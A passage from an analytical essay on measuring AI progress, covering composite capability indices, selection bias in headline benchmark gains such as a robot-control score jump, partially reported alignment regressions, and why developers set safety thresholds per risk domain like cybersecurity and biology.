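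By that standard, results did not change between February and the latest test, while the ECI rose by roughly 10 points. The marks suggest that models now do a good part of each job, so the flat result may come from all-or-nothing scoring, as it can with long answers. It is still informative for an employer who has to finish or redo the work. However, the tasks changed between the two tests, so the flat result isn't clear evidence of a plateau.

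#### Losses that developers report, or cause

Developers usually describe losses in less detail than gains. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports Anthropic's statement that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 did as well as or better than recent models on most measures of alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. "Most" suggests that they did worse on some, and a user would need to know which ones and by how much.

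Other losses are deliberate. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same underlying model, but Fable has filters on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. When a filter catches a request, the older Opus 4.8 answers it instead, according to The Decoder. A tester who measured only Fable could therefore find a plateau in cybersecurity between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, even though customers with permission could use the missing ability in Mythos.

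GPT-5.6 Sol scored 2.4 points higher than GPT-5.5 on the general ECI, even though it did worse on some individual items. These losses are small compared with the jump in cybersecurity, and a few cases are not enough to infer how often large losses occur.

### Which results get noticed

These cases are not a random sample. Designers build new benchmarks from tasks that current models fail, so scores start near zero and can only rise. Tests on which scores stay near zero for years attract little attention unless the failure is surprising, as with a board game. Hong and colleagues add that designers often calibrate tests to track AI progress and prefer tasks that are easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train for the test. Epoch AI warns that developers may pick results that make a model look good, and it tries to balance these with its own runs and independent leaderboards.

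A new model's largest gain is likely to attract press coverage, but it is also especially likely to mislead. Suppose a developer tests a model on 20 benchmarks and has made no unusual progress on any of them. If the gains vary around their expected values with a standard deviation of 14 points, the most positive deviation among the 20 will average about 26 points.

Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on RoboDojo, which tests control of a simulated two-armed robot, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%, according to figures printed in Hindustan Times. The two releases were less than three months apart, enough time for a gain of about 3.5 points on the ECI. If RoboDojo scores rose with the ECI as steeply as ARC-AGI scores do, that gain would have taken the score to 44%. With WeirdML's slope, it would have taken the score to 34%. The actual score was 21 points above the first estimate and 31 above the second. On FrontierSWE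 v2, a coding test, the same update raised the score from 56.3% to 69.9%, which the expected ECI gain could explain on a steep benchmark.

The RoboDojo result could be a real jump. Both scores are in the middle of the scale, where log-odds are reliable, and Astra scored 29.8%, so the older level wasn't specific to one developer. But 21 to 31 points is also about what we would expect from the best of 20 ordinary results. A second robot benchmark, chosen before anyone saw the scores, would be better evidence than any further analysis of this one. Artificial Analysis' general index has no robot-control test, so it wouldn't reflect the gain in either case.

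### Why safety thresholds are set by domain

Developers don't use a model's ECI to decide whether it is too dangerous to release freely. OpenAI's safety framework has separate levels for different kinds of risk, and *Path to Astra* (2026) names Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A dangerous skill is a risk however well or badly the model does in other fields. A model that writes working exploits is a danger to a hospital's network even if it is bad at reading charts, but a compensatory score would make it look less dangerous because of that weakness.

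A threshold on the composite would also flag the wrong models. A threshold at an ECI of 165 would flag Astra but not Fable 5.1, even though they differ by only 2 points and the uncertainty could easily reverse their order. No one could tell from either score whether a model was dangerous in hacking, in biology or not at all. A small model trained only to attack networks might never come close to 165.

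Safeguards are also specific to a field. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*, GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and OpenAI restricted it to approved security customers. Anthropic offers Mythos through separate programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. To decide who can use each model, a developer needs to know which ability has become risky enough to restrict.

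Domain thresholds cover only the fields someone has chosen to list, and a score for a whole field can hide as much as a general one, as the difference between finding and exploiting software flaws shows. This is a reason to define a threshold by a specific capability, such as completing an attack on a realistic network without help, and to test for it directly. AISI's experience with Mythos Preview suggests testing more than once, because AISI had already evaluated the model before a later version first completed both simulated attacks.
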